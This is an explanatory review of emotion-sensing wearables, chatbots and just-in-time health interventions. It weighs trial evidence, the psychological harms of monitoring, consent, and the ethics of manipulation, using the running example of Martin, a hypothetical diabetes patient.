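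*Adaptive Just-in-Time Intervention to Reduce Everyday Stress Responses* (Johnson, Zawadzki and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger trial that enrolled 213 adults. Participants answer eight short surveys a day, and those in the treatment group get a brief exercise when they report a stronger reaction to stress than is usual for them. The control group answers the same surveys and has access to the same stress education. Wearable devices measure sleep and physical activity, so the trial can test whether relieving stress changes people's health behavior. When the plan was published, the team had finished enrolling participants but had not begun the analysis.

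### Chatbots, robots and exercise machines

Chatbots have more randomised evidence than sensors. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 14 trials with 6,314 people and found an average effect of 0.30 on problems such as depression and anxiety. By the same calculation as before, about 62% of chatbot users ended up better off than the average person without one.

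That average only just reached statistical significance, and the effect varied widely. The team estimated that the true effect in a new setting could plausibly lie between −0.85, which would be serious harm, and 1.67, which would be better than almost any treatment. The trials also differed greatly. In one, ChatGPT helped explain knee replacement to patients deciding whether to consent. Another compared a chatbot with a nurse hotline for parents in Hong Kong, and a third took place in an English-speaking course in China.

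None of this shows that responding to emotion is what helps. The review excluded trials in which the comparison group also used a chatbot, so the 0.30 effect includes any effect of novelty, information and company. Chatbots designed mainly for social contact did better than those designed for tasks, which fits the idea that emotional warmth matters, but 14 trials are too few to rule out that other differences between the two types explain the result.

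The study of the stress chatbot described earlier came closer to a proper test, because both groups had a chatbot and only one had the smart ring. The ring brought no significant extra relief.

Companion robots need the same kind of comparison. A robot that moves and makes noises may well cheer up a lonely man in a care home even if it can't tell whether he is sad. To test whether the emotion recognition helps, researchers would have to give every participant a robot and switch off the recognition for half of them.

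Rehabilitation machines can adapt without reading feelings, for example by making an exercise easier after three failed lifts. A machine that also uses the patient's pulse and sweat should be compared with one of these, based on how much movement the patient regains or how much they practise at home. Engagement during the session is easier to measure but could be misleading. If the machine makes the exercise easier every time it detects frustration, the patient might enjoy the session more but do less work and recover more slowly.

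### Help that does not depend on feelings

Some of the best results come from programmes that react to what people do or where they are. *An Automated, Online Feasibility Randomized Controlled Trial of a Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention* tested Quit Sense, an app that helps smokers learn which situations make them smoke and supports them when they are in one. All 209 smokers in the trial got a text message pointing them to the National Health Service's stop-smoking website, and a randomly chosen half were also invited to install the app.

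Six months later, a saliva test confirmed that 12 of 104 people in the Quit Sense group (11.5%) had stopped smoking, compared with 3 of the 105 others (2.9%). The difference is probably not due to chance, but with 15 successes in total, its size is very uncertain. Only 39% of the saliva samples came back usable, and if people who liked the app were more willing to post one, the gap would look larger than it is. The trial tested the whole app, so it doesn't show whether the timing of the support mattered.

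The Quit Sense trial is still more informative for patients than most of the sensor studies, because it measured smoking, which causes disease, checked it with a laboratory test and followed up after six months. Use of the app was ordinary, as about three quarters of those invited installed it and set a quit date, and half of those used it for more than a week.

Van Genugten and colleagues describe another example, HeartSteps, which encourages physical activity. When phone data show that someone has been sitting still, it suggests a walk of 500 to 1,000 steps if they are at home on a fine weekend, or standing up if they are at work. They also cite a meta-analysis in which JITAIs had moderate to large effects on outcomes such as weight loss and stopping smoking. These effects are larger than the 0.15 for mental health, perhaps because a phone can measure sitting still far better than worry.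 However, the comparison is only suggestive, because the figures come from different kinds of trial and measure different outcomes.

The weight programme based on self-determination theory also provides good evidence that it's possible to change how patients feel without technology to detect their feelings. The workshops for diabetes distress provide weaker evidence.

### From calmer to healthier

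The trials differ in how directly their outcomes measure patients' health. The table shows what each main trial's comparison can isolate and which of its outcomes is closest to health.

| Trial | What sets off the support | What the comparison can isolate | Outcome nearest to health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwerdtfeger and colleagues | HRV, or chance | Sensor timing against random timing | HRV over the next ten minutes |
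| Vinci and colleagues | Sensors that registered only calm or smoke-free moments | A message against none, at those moments | Feelings minutes later |
| Battalio and colleagues | Sensors, in stressed and calm minutes | Both the message and the timing | Smoking in the next two hours |
| Bögemann and colleagues | Questionnaire and wristband together | One exercise against another | Use of the exercises |
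| Kunas | HRV or reported mood | More against less personalisation | Stress over six weeks |
| Johnson and colleagues | Reported stress | The triggered exercises as a whole | Sleep and physical activity |
| Quit Sense | Situations linked to smoking | The whole app | Verified abstinence at six months |

None of these trials measured blood sugar, hospital admissions or whether people took their medicines. The participants were mostly students, employees, smokers and healthy middle-aged adults. To show that sensor-triggered support helps people with a long-term illness look after themselves, trials would have to enrol such patients and last longer than two weeks, because people may follow prompts while the device is new and then stop.

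Such a trial would also have to be large. An ordinary randomised trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect if the number of people in each group is roughly 15.7 divided by the square of the effect size. Detecting the average effect of 0.15 takes about 700 people per group. If sensing were responsible for a third of that effect, or 0.05, detecting its contribution would take about 6,300 per group. The RELAX trial, with about 23 people per group, could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 or more, which is over five times the average benefit of the programmes in the meta-analysis.

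Micro-randomised trials avoid part of this problem because each person supplies dozens of comparisons. Schwerdtfeger and colleagues calculated that 51 people would be enough to detect an effect of 0.15 in their trial. The design is therefore a cheap way to screen ideas. If a sensor does no better than random timing over the next ten minutes, there is little reason to pay for a year-long trial of it.

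A trial for Martin's problem could measure glucose testing directly, without first establishing whether his watch can recognise fear. Researchers could randomly assign people with type 2 diabetes to usual care, a meter group or a wristband group. After each high reading, the meter group would get a short question, then an explanation or a call from the nurse, depending on the answer. The wristband group would get the same question and follow-up, but the detector would choose when. After a year, the researchers would count the after-lunch tests and compare HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. If the meter group did better than usual care and the wristband group did no better than the meter group, the health service could keep the questions and leave out the wristband.

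## Can monitoring a patient's feelings do harm?

Monitoring makes some patients feel worse. In interviews, people with depression or bipolar disorder describe worry, guilt and an urge to keep checking, although trials have found no clear harm on average. Those trials tested mood diaries and phone apps, not detectors that infer anxiety from the pulse. The nearest evidence for detectors comes from studies of heart-rhythm alerts and from experiments that gave people false readings.

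### When the reading causes the worry

Suppose Martin's watch displays a stress score 10 points above his usual level. He wonders what is wrong, his pulse quickens and the score climbs. If every extra point worries him enough to add another 0.3 points, the first 10 points add 3, those 3 add 0.9, and the score levels off about 14 points above normal. If every extra point adds 0.8, it levels off 50 points above normal. If every extra point adds a full point, the score keeps climbing, and he may end up with something like a panic attack. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a display that hardly affects most people could be very distressing for a few. *Smart watches, health trackers can cause anxiety among some users* (Murphy, 2026) describes a similar cycle of worry and reassurance-seeking in people who watch their bodies too closely.

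People with atrial fibrillation often wear smartwatches that can alert them to an irregular heartbeat. In *Wearable Devices, Health Care Use, and Psychological Well-Being* (2024), Lindsey Rosman and colleagues at the University of North Carolina compared 83 patients who used a wearable with 89 who did not. The users were more preoccupied with their symptoms and more concerned about their treatment. About one in five users felt anxious after an irregular-rhythm alert, and a similar share always contacted their doctor. Over nine months, the users also had more heart tests and ablations, procedures that scar small areas of the heart to block faulty signals.

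The watches may not have caused the worry, since frightened patients may be more likely to buy one. Rosman's team acknowledges this, according to HCPLive's *Wearable heart rate tracking linked to increased anxiety in AFib patients*. It is also unclear whether the patients needed the extra care. A larger study, *Association of Wearable Device Use With Pulse Rate and Health Care Use*, followed 16,320 patients for 90 days. Wearable users again received more care, but their pulse rates were no better than those of similar patients without a device.

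In *Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals*, researchers gave 6,765 adults an Apple Watch and followed up those who received an alert. Of the 76 people they assessed, 32 said the alert had made them anxious. Fifty-nine sent in an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and 52 of these were normal. Atrial fibrillation can come and go, so a normal ECG doesn't prove that the alert was false. Still, doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation in only a few of the 86 people with alerts. Those patients probably benefited, because the condition can cause strokes and is treatable.

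An ECG can confirm or rule out a possible heart problem, but Martin has no such test for the label "probably stressed". However, a stress alert is less frightening than an alert about the heart, so anxiety may be less common with emotion detectors than it was in the heart studies.

Other findings are more reassuring, but they don't test the loop directly. *Technology engagement is associated with higher perceived physical well-being in stroke patients* found that changes in anxiety were similar whether or not patients had owned a smartwatch before doctors prescribed one. Because all of them got a watch, the comparison can't show what effect the watch had. In *Mindfulness-based stress reduction training supplemented with physiological signals from smartwatch*, participants' stress fell, but their anxiety and depression did not. The researchers think that noticing bodily signals helps only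 people who can accept them without worrying, which is hard for an anxious patient.

### Being told how one feels

A label can also change how people interpret a feeling they already have. *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), by Victoria Hollis and colleagues, tested this with 64 people and a sensor that recorded electrodermal activity. The system presented the signal to one group as a sign of being "stressed" and to another as a sign of being "alert and engaged", and gave a third group no interpretation. The labels significantly influenced how people judged their own emotions. Participants described ways of checking whether the system was right, but they still deferred to it. Some overrode their own judgement because they believed the system had privileged information about their feelings.

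Skin conductance rises with both pleasant and unpleasant arousal, so neither label was a lie. But a company that calls its figure a "stress score" makes the same choice as the researchers who wrote "stressed", and may lead excited people to believe they are anxious.

People who are sure of their feelings seem less likely to be harmed by monitoring. *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025), a small study of smartwatch readings that contradicted how people felt, found that users trusted themselves when they were certain. Readings worse than they felt still sometimes worried them. Better readings cheered some users up, but a few felt that the watch was dismissing their distress.

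In one interview study, a person with depression would fill in a questionnaire while in a decent mood and get a result suggesting their mood was much worse. "This would make me doubt my ability to assess my inner state," the person said, and the doubt lowered their mood further. No sensor was involved, so asking patients how they feel can also cause this problem if software then scores and interprets the answers.

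A related concern is that a system designed to make people calmer or happier will make them feel like failures. Hollis (2018), in *On Being 'Fitter, Happier, and More Productive'*, tested this in two studies. In the first, people used a stress tracker during a maths exam in a laboratory. Some were told it was for reducing stress, some were told it was for accurate self-knowledge, and some were given no purpose. A further group also got a relaxation strategy. In the second study, people recorded their moods in a web app for 21 days, aiming either to become more positive or to know themselves better, while a control group only filled in surveys at the start and end. Well-being did not differ significantly between the groups in either study, which is good evidence against a large harm, at least over three weeks. People with the self-knowledge goal felt more successful and were more engaged,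 which is a reason to prefer that goal anyway.

### False calm

A false reading might calm people rather than upset them. *Physiological feedback technology for real-time emotion regulation* describes an experiment by Azevedo and colleagues, who told people that they would soon have to speak in public. While they prepared, some felt vibrations like a heartbeat, 20% slower than their own resting pulse. They were less anxious and had lower skin conductance than people who felt no vibrations.

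*Translation Effectiveness of Offset Heart Rate Biofeedback as a Mindless Intervention* summarises two further laboratory experiments that used vibrations 30% slower than the wearer's current pulse, so someone whose heart beat 90 times a minute would feel 63 taps. In the first experiment, the researchers told participants that this was their real heart rate. In the second, they said that it might or might not be. People who felt the slower taps reported less anxiety than people who had no intervention, so the method may work without an outright lie. One explanation is that the body adjusts to match a steady rhythm. But the comparison group felt no vibration, so gentle tapping at any speed, or the distraction alone, might have worked as well.

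The effect is also fragile. Menyhart and Gleary had people with varying fear of heights walk towards the edge of a flat roof 20 metres up while listening to a heartbeat. People were less anxious when the beats were slow and quiet or fast and loud than when they were slow and loud or fast and quiet. Speed on its own made little difference.

These methods could help before a speech or an injection, leaving aside whether it is right to steer someone's feelings this way. They are riskier at home, where slow taps on the wrist might reassure someone whose heart is pounding because of low blood sugar.

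### The burden of reporting and of being watched

Astill Wright, Shajan and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Monitoring, Mood Tracking, and Ambulatory Assessment Interventions*, pooled eight randomised trials with 1,230 people who had depression or bipolar disorder. The monitoring groups recorded their mood at least weekly for three months or more. The table shows how they differed from the control groups in standard deviations, and a negative number means that the monitoring groups had fewer symptoms.

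| Symptoms | Average difference | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Mania, in bipolar disorder | −0.16 | −0.34 to 0.01 |
| Depression, in bipolar disorder | −0.08 | −0.31 to 0.15 |
| Depression, after 6 months | −0.21 | −0.54 to 0.12 |
| Depression, after 12 months | −0.25 | −0.49 to 0.00 |

All four averages lean towards benefit. A large average harm looks unlikely, but a small one is still possible. For depression in bipolar disorder, the margin of error includes a worsening of 0.15, as big as the average benefit of the just-in-time programmes in von Lützow's meta-analysis.

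Monitoring could also have done some harm that the trials didn't detect, because every programme included other help that might have offset it, such as coaching, exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, or a nurse who phoned when a patient's records got worse. In two Danish trials, depressive symptoms tended to be worse in the monitoring group despite the nurse, though this could be due to chance. Only one of the eight trials reported adverse effects. Three people in that trial found the monitoring stressful and one found it unhelpful. None of the trials asked people about their mood several times a day, as many emotion-aware programmes do.

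Interviews give a clearer picture of what goes wrong. *The user experience of ambulatory assessment and mood monitoring in depression* (Astill Wright, Majid and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 14 studies with 457 participants, and all 11 studies that looked into negative effects found some. Some people felt foreboding when warned that their mood might dip, and feared that reading the warning would make it come true. Others avoided the questions when they felt low and then felt guilty about it. One person found it demotivating that their app pointed out their poor sleep every morning. A companion review, *The User Experience of Ambulatory Assessment and Mood Monitoring in Bipolar Disorder*, found seven studies in which people felt that monitoring had worsened their mood or anxiety, and some users found it hard to step away from monitoring. Interviews can't show how common these reactions are, but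 they explain how an average near zero could include people who are considerably worse off.

Passive sensing removes some of this burden. Many people with depression disliked answering the same gloomy questions every day and welcomed a device that collected data by itself. But it adds the feeling of being watched. In *Ethical considerations for integrating multimodal computer perception and neurotechnology*, Hurley, Sonig and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 people, including teenagers, their caregivers, clinicians and developers, about technology that infers feelings from sensors. Twenty-four raised concerns about patients being too aware of the monitoring or not aware enough. One teenager expected to start acting for the devices, worried that "it might be changing me", and thought she might have to hide feelings even from herself. One caregiver feared that monitoring would add to her daughter's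 existing condition.

Most of these interviewees were imagining the technology rather than using it. *Stakeholder Perspectives on Humanistic Implementation of Computer Perception in Health Care* (Kostick-Quenet, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of 102 interviews by much the same team. Eighteen of 20 caregivers and 16 of 20 clinicians raised possible harms to patients, but only 4 of 20 adolescents did. The adults may foresee problems that teenagers don't, or they may underestimate how quickly people get used to a wristband. Many of the people with depression who wore one soon stopped noticing it.

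### When the reading is wrong

Anxiety detectors are often wrong in daily life, so what patients and clinicians do with a mistaken reading matters. The table shows some possibilities for Martin, assuming he uses insulin.

| Error | What Martin might do | What his nurse might do |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm: he is calm, but the watch shows "stressed" | Worry, or mute the app and miss later messages | Ring him needlessly, and take the next alarm less seriously |
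| Missed crisis: he is desperate, but the watch shows nothing unusual | Conclude that he is fine and not ask for help | Skip a call that she would otherwise have made |
| Wrong cause: his blood sugar is low, but the watch shows "stressed" | Do a breathing exercise instead of eating something sweet | Suggest counselling instead of checking his insulin dose |

Clinicians in Kostick-Quenet's study worried about missed events and excessive alerts. Interviewees also warned that false alarms could lead to unnecessary tests, treatment or stigma before a human expert checked the finding. A false alarm that sends a crisis team to a patient's home could damage the patient's trust for years.

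The harm done by a missed crisis depends on what the detector replaced. Suppose that 10 of a clinic's patients become seriously depressed in a year, and that the nurse's regular phone calls would pick up 6 of them. A detector that catches half of all cases would find about 2 of the other 4, so the calls and the detector together would catch about 8, two more than the calls alone. If the clinic dropped the calls because it had the detector, it would catch only 5, one fewer than with the calls alone.

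*Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools* points out that people's trust in such systems does not always match how well they work, so a clinic may be tempted to drop the calls. Scholars and clinicians in Kostick-Quenet's interviews feared that doctors would accept the software's suggestions uncritically and gradually lose the habit of questioning them. Clinicians also thought that patients who expect a device to speak for them might become less able to describe their own experience. The study did not measure these effects, but they are plausible, because participants in Hollis's experiment deferred to a label within a single study.

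Telling patients that a reading is uncertain can also do harm. In *Patient experiences with a smartwatch 1L-ECG versus traditional Holter monitoring*, normal results reassured people, but "unreadable" ones left some feeling insecure. An emotion detector should probably display nothing when its confidence is low.

People with depression also worry that an app will replace human contact. It doesn't have to, since in the Danish programmes a nurse looked at patients' data and got in touch with them, which is more contact than many patients otherwise have. But a health service that buys sensors to save staff time will probably give patients less human contact.

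### Who gains and who is most at risk

Many patients like monitoring, for good reasons. People with depression said it helped them spot patterns, gave them something concrete to show a clinician and reassured them that somebody was keeping an eye on them. In *Experiences of Patients With Atrial Fibrillation Using Technology to Personalize Self-Care Decision-Making*, some patients used their watches to work out what triggered an episode. One had learned to cut back on alcohol, caffeine and commitments when episodes became more frequent.

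Some trials also found health benefits. A web programme for recurrent depression, eCare for Moods, kept about one extra patient in recovery for every eight who used it. It combined mood tracking with a care manager, therapy exercises and a discussion group, so the tracking may have contributed little. A phone programme for bipolar disorder reduced relapses only among patients whose risk was already low, which suggests that monitoring suits people who are fairly stable.

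No trial has tested who is harmed most, so any list of vulnerable patients is partly guesswork. People who already worry about their health are probably most at risk, because they react most strongly to a bad reading. Astill Wright and colleagues suggest that monitoring may do most harm to people who cope with depression by suppressing it and have no other way of coping. They also mention people with paranoia and those in abusive relationships, where a partner may already be using monitoring to control them. Clinicians and others in Kostick-Quenet's study had a similar concern about psychosis, since a patient may experience a sensor as surveillance. People newly diagnosed with bipolar disorder may not yet have the self-knowledge that tracking requires. People who have trouble identifying their own feelings seem especially likely to defer to the label a device gives them.

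Martin is also at some risk, more of avoidance than of panic. He already skips a glucose test because he doesn't want to see the number, and a daily stress chart would give him another number to avoid. He might leave the watch in a drawer, then feel guilty about that as well as the test. His nurse could ask him beforehand whether he wants to see any readings, and check after two weeks whether wearing the watch is making him feel worse.

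## When does emotional support undermine a patient's autonomy?

Suppose that after a year of messages from his watch, Martin tests after lunch every day. Then he learns that the programme timed those messages for the minutes when he was most frightened. His health is better and the watch has caused him no distress, but he may still feel manipulated, and that complaint is about his autonomy.

### Whose decision is it?

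In ethics, *autonomy* is the capacity to make one's own decisions and act on them, not just the feeling of choosing. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, describe two conditions for it. *Competency* means being able to think through a choice, form an intention and carry it out. *Authenticity* means that people would endorse their goals and reasons as their own if they reflected on them. They only need to be able to reflect in this way, since hardly anyone does so for every choice. People also learn how to choose from others, so autonomy doesn't require managing alone, and a patient who relies on a daughter, a nurse and a pill box can be fully autonomous.

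Martin skips his test because he would rather not know the result. Fear may be stopping him from taking a test he intends to take, in which case he lacks competency at that moment and help would restore it. Or he may have thought about it and decided that he prefers not to know, in which case his nurse can argue with him but should not use software to bypass his decision. A pulse reading would look the same in both cases.

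### The case for sensing

The argument that affect sensing supports autonomy has four steps:

1. Many patients have health goals that they endorse on reflection.
2. Feelings sometimes stop them from acting on those goals.
3. Software that detects the feeling can offer help at the right moment.
4. So the software helps patients do what they already want to do.

If the first three steps are true of a patient, the conclusion follows. The third is currently the weakest, since wearables detect anxiety poorly in daily life and support timed by sensors has not clearly worked better than support given at random times. The second can also fail, because a patient may have a reason for the feeling. If a woman dreads a new tablet because the last one made her faint, her dread is based on evidence about the tablet and isn't an obstacle to her goals. The first step fails whenever the goal is the clinic's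 rather than the patient's.

An interview study from Germany shows that it matters whose goal a device serves. For *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance*, Löbe and Petersen (2025) interviewed 12 people with dementia, most of them in the early stages, and 15 family caregivers about several devices, which they described using short stories and comic strips. Interviewees were positive overall about a GPS bracelet that would let someone go for a walk or do the shopping alone, although they worried about being tracked. They were much more critical of a camera that would detect early signs of negative emotions such as aggression, alert caregivers and suggest what to do. The bracelet helps its wearer do something the wearer wants, while the camera mostly helps other people prevent something they don't want.

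### Agreeing to something that never stops

Consent to an operation works because patients know roughly what the surgeon will do, can refuse, and can expect the operation to end. Continuous inference about feelings differs on each point. Nobody can tell Martin on the first day what his watch data will suggest about him in November, or what a later version of the software will infer from the same pulse readings. *Human Subjects Protection and Technology in Prevention Science* acknowledges that the risks of continuous monitoring are not yet known, and argues that consent documents cannot sensibly list every possible risk.

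Sensing also takes away an ordinary way of refusing to discuss a feeling, keeping a straight face. Some engineers treat such concealment as a technical problem. Hartmann, Rubeis and Primc (2024), in *Healthy and Happy?*, reviewed 15 emotion-recognition systems for *ambient assisted living*, in which home sensors track the daily activities of older or ill people so that they need less help. The designers of one system, a pair of glasses, regard facial expressions as only "apparent" emotions because a depressed person can fake a smile, so they use bodily signals to find the "real" ones. Hartmann and colleagues defend a right to *emotional privacy*, which includes deciding to hide what one feels. Agreeing to wear the glasses does not necessarily mean agreeing to give up that right.

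Withdrawing is difficult for people who don't know or don't remember that a system is monitoring them. Another of the 15 systems is a couch with hidden sensors that record posture and movement so that a lamp can be adjusted to match the sitter's mood. A visitor who sits on it has not agreed to be monitored, and its owner may forget that it is recording. Someone with dementia may agree to the monitoring and, a few days later, not remember that it is happening. Some of Löbe and Petersen's interviewees thought that consent would be possible only in a private home, because too many people are present in nursing home rooms.

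These are good objections to a single signature on the first day, but researchers can ask for consent in other ways. *Centering Lived Experience in Developing Digital Interventions for Suicide and Self-injurious Behaviors* discusses "participatory sensing", in which people help decide what data a project collects and how. A patient might allow sleep tracking but not voice recording, or allow sensing at home but not at work. Researchers could ask again after two weeks, when patients know what the monitoring is like. People with early dementia could say in advance what they would accept later. Many of the German interviewees with dementia refused the devices for now but could imagine using them if their illness progressed.

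But the woman who agreed to a camera at 70 may be visibly upset by it at 78, and her distress should then outweigh her advance decision. For most other patients, asking questions solves much of the problem. Martin can refuse a question by not answering it, and when he does answer, he knows exactly what he has revealed.

### Which feelings need correcting?

A system that sends help when it detects a feeling has to treat that feeling as a problem. Seven of Hartmann's 15 systems go on to intervene, generally to move people towards positive emotions. One robot, for instance, suggests going out or meeting people, and tells caregivers about low mood or "strange behaviour" such as staying in bed too long. The pattern extends beyond assisted living. *From Regulation to Support* (Liu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of technology that intervenes in emotions in care settings, and 20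 of them aimed to reduce negative feelings, increase positive ones or both.

The objection is that negative feelings are often appropriate. Hartmann and colleagues draw on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who holds that emotions tell people what matters to them. A widower grieves because his wife mattered to him, and a woman who can no longer climb her own stairs is upset because she is losing a life she valued. A patient who fears a bad scan result is afraid of a real harm. Software that treats these feelings as problems to fix gets something wrong about the person, even when it labels the feelings correctly.

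Soothing an angry patient can leave the cause of the anger unaddressed. For example, a nursing-home resident might be furious because staff have put her to bed at half past six again. A camera detects her agitation, an aide calms her down, and the home records a success, even though nobody has dealt with her complaint about bedtime. One caregiver in the German study compared being calmed at every first sign of emotion to being medicated, and added that "aggression is just part of life, too".

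A personal baseline makes this problem worse. One of Hartmann's systems learns what a normal day looks like for each user and alerts a relative or nurse when a day differs. The widower's day will not be normal on the anniversary of his wife's death, and there's no reason it should be.

Defenders of regulation reasonably reply that people often want to feel an emotion less strongly. Someone with panic attacks doesn't value the panic as a message about life. A caregiver in the German study thought a warning of coming aggression mattered for her own quality of life, since the effects of a bad argument last much longer than ten minutes. A feeling can also be appropriate but far too strong, as when a patient is right to take a lump seriously but hasn't slept for two weeks. Liu and colleagues accept that regulation can work well for people who know clearly how they want to feel.

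Designers seldom ask patients what emotional support they want. Of the seven studies in Liu's review that tried to increase positive feelings, only three designed the system with the people receiving care. Two others consulted therapists or nursing-home staff instead. All 12 studies that tried to reduce negative feelings reported promising results, but some participants had side effects that did not show in the averages. For example, one wearable slowly stroked the skin to reduce anxiety, but in competitive settings some wearers took this as consolation, which made them feel weak.

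Liu and colleagues propose "emotion support" as an alternative, in which technology makes room for a feeling without trying to change it. One study in their review supported young women with cancer who were deciding whether to have treatment to preserve their fertility. It used interactive videos of other patients to reassure them that feelings could change from one stage of the decision to the next. Another let children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) combine several emojis to show a mixed mood. This approach is less presumptuous than a prompt to cheer up, but it still rests on the norm that acknowledging feelings is good for people, and some patients would rather talk about something else, such as football. Liu and colleagues recognise that people may want solitude, so such a system also needs to be able to leave them alone.

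### A prompt that works because he is afraid

*Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* describes how designers of just-in-time programmes try to identify states of "vulnerability", when a person is susceptible to a harmful change in behaviour, and states of receptivity. A loan company could also exploit knowledge of when people are vulnerable, and critics therefore worry that support becomes manipulation when it arrives as a patient is least able to resist it.

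Susser and colleagues distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which are more open. Persuasion offers people reasons they can weigh. Coercion removes their acceptable alternatives, and they usually know it. *Manipulation* is covert. The manipulator intentionally influences a decision by exploiting a weakness in how the person decides, and the person is not aware of this and could not easily discover it.

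Martin's programme sends him the same message on 40 mornings: "The after-lunch test shows whether your morning tablet is working." He does the test on 5 of the 20 mornings when he is calm and on 11 of the 20 when he is frightened. The programme's designers notice this and start sending the message only when he is frightened. It is hard to say whether they are manipulating him, because the message is true, the test is good for him, and he wants to keep his sight.

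By Susser's definition, the reminders timed by Martin's fear are manipulative if nobody has told him about the timing. He agreed to reminders but not to this timing, and he could hardly work it out for himself. Susser and colleagues give a similar example of a psychiatrist whose advertisements reach people suspected of having depression at the hours when they feel worst. In their view, manipulation does harm even when it is benevolent and serves a goal the person shares, as Martin does, because it makes it harder for people to understand their own reasons for acting. They allow that a large enough benefit can outweigh this harm, but expect such cases to be rare.

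On this account, the remedy is simply to tell Martin why he is getting the message. It could end with "Sent now because this morning's reading was high and you told us that high readings frighten you." Whether he still tests as often would then show whether the message's influence depended on his not knowing the reason for it.

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, proposes an *indifference criterion*, under which an influence is manipulative if it aims at an effect and the method was not chosen to show the person reasons. Klenk's test case is a digital health assistant that checks a user's purchases and writes, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." The criterion does not require the influence to be hidden, because Klenk argues that people can be manipulated by methods they notice. An estate agent may fill a house with the smell of fresh cookies,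 and buyers who see through the trick are still its targets. Companies that make a subscription exhausting to cancel don't hide this from the customers who are trying to cancel. Klenk also argues that defining manipulation as hidden puts the burden on the victims, who are supposed to escape by becoming more alert.

This criterion draws the line differently in the hard case. Suppose two programmes send Martin the same words at the same minute. In one, his nurse chose the message because it answers the question a high reading raises. In the other, a bandit algorithm selected it because it produced the most tests, and would have sent the shaming message if that had produced more. Only the second programme manipulates him, even though he could not tell the two apart that day. The difference matters later because the second programme will switch to shaming him if that starts to produce more tests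 in March.

Klenk admits that the criterion needs work. It isn't clear what counts as showing someone reasons, and a strict reading might classify every generative AI system as manipulative, which would make the criterion useless. One workable compromise is for clinicians and patients to write a list of true, relevant messages and let the algorithm choose among them. The algorithm would still choose without regard to reasons, but it couldn't choose a false or irrelevant message.

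Manipulation may not always undermine people's autonomy, either. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, Klenk and Hancock (2019) imagine a self-improvement app called Breakthrough. It reminds its user, Cordula, of her goals, points out where social convention may have shaped them, and encourages her to revise them. She drops several old friends to train for a triathlon and, on reflection, endorses every step. Klenk and Hancock think the app has manipulated her but she is still autonomous.

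The example is less clear than they suggest. Breakthrough gives Cordula reasons openly, and the case may seem wrong because she has handed over so much of her life to it. But they usefully conclude that researchers should test whether a technology reduces people's autonomy, not infer it from a definition. Martin's nurse could explain the timing to him on a calm evening and ask whether he wants it to continue.

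Another experiment could test why fear makes the message work by comparing it with a bare "Test now" on mornings when Martin is frightened. The high reading may raise a question that the message answers, or he may do whatever might end the fear. If "Test now" works just as well, the reason given in the message contributes nothing, and he might as readily have bought a useless supplement.

The prompt seems defensible if Martin agreed to its timing while calm, and if the message shows why he received it and gives him a true reason to test. These conditions would not justify using a moment of fear to sell him something, ask for access to more of his data or change his treatment, because those decisions would affect him long after the fear had passed.

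The poor accuracy of wrist detectors gives patients a little protection from companies that would exploit their weak moments, but companies can find those moments in other ways. Martin's meter shows his bad mornings without any emotion detector, and a patient who types "I can't face this" to a chatbot reveals a weak moment directly.

### When refusing costs too much

Someone who dislikes a fitness tracker can stop wearing it, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that people in need of care rely on assisted-living systems to manage their daily lives, so they are in a weaker position to refuse. If the emotion sensor comes in the same package as the fall alarm, a man who lives alone can reject the sensor only by giving up the alarm. After he accepts a system that only dims the lights when it detects sadness, a change of settings could make it start notifying his children.

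Other people in the house may hold most of the power. Some of the German interviewees feared that caregivers would use emotion recognition to get more socially acceptable behaviour from the people they cared for. Many caregivers were willing to limit a relative's privacy and independence for safety, while some people with dementia would have accepted more risk in return for privacy or independence. A woman whose daughter cooks her meals may find it hard to object when the daughter installs a camera. She may learn to look cheerful, which would make the camera's readings less accurate and leave her daughter knowing less about how she feels than before.

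The best reply to the argument is that dependence existed before sensors did. A person who needs help with washing and dressing is already observed by relatives and care workers, and the alternative to monitoring at home may be a nursing home with even less freedom. An exhausted husband who gets an early warning might be able to keep caring for his wife for another year. Technology can also give the weaker person more power. Liu and colleagues describe toys that give young children another way to show their parents how they feel.

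This reply justifies some monitoring for some people, but it doesn't justify tying the fall alarm to the emotion sensor or designing a system to avoid asking people what they want. Another of Hartmann's 15 systems estimates the emotions of groups in nursing homes and reschedules their activities with as little interaction as possible, because its designers consider interaction intrusive. Residents might well prefer to be asked which activities they want.

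### What people say they would accept

The most direct evidence on acceptance comes from an online survey in China. In *Conditional acceptance of emotion-recognition-enabled smart care devices for home-based rehabilitation*, Yi, Song and colleagues (2026) surveyed 506 adults in February 2026, 339 as possible future users and 167 as family caregivers. Everyone read a short description of imaginary devices for rehabilitation and elderly care. The table shows some of the answers from the whole sample.

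| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| Would be willing to try such a device | 86.6% |
| Would be more willing if its privacy practices were transparent | 87.2% |
| Worry about leaks or misuse of emotional data | 57.9% |
| Distrust a machine's accuracy in recognising emotions | 54.5% |
| Prefer wearable sensors to other kinds of sensing | 61.3% |
| If it detects pain or discomfort, it should ask the user what to do | 50.2% |
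| If it detects pain or discomfort, it should pause or ease off at once | 40.1% |

Most people were interested, and many of them were also worried. Yi and colleagues asked the caregivers, but not the possible users, who should have the final say after the device has recognised an emotion. Of the caregivers, 66.5% chose the user and 21.0% wanted the device to handle it automatically. The caregivers also seemed a little keener on the devices than the possible users were, and less worried about the data, but the team did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

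The disagreement over pain is fairly easy to resolve. An exercise machine can stop at once, which is the safe option, and then ask the patient whether to continue.

Some respondents' answers are hard to reconcile with the ethical arguments. Of the respondents, 73.9% would let a device remember what makes them angry or sad to avoid it later, which is what critics of emotional correction object to. "Invisible health manager" was an ideal role for the device according to 79.6%. They probably meant that it should be unobtrusive, but software that people don't notice could also more easily influence them covertly.

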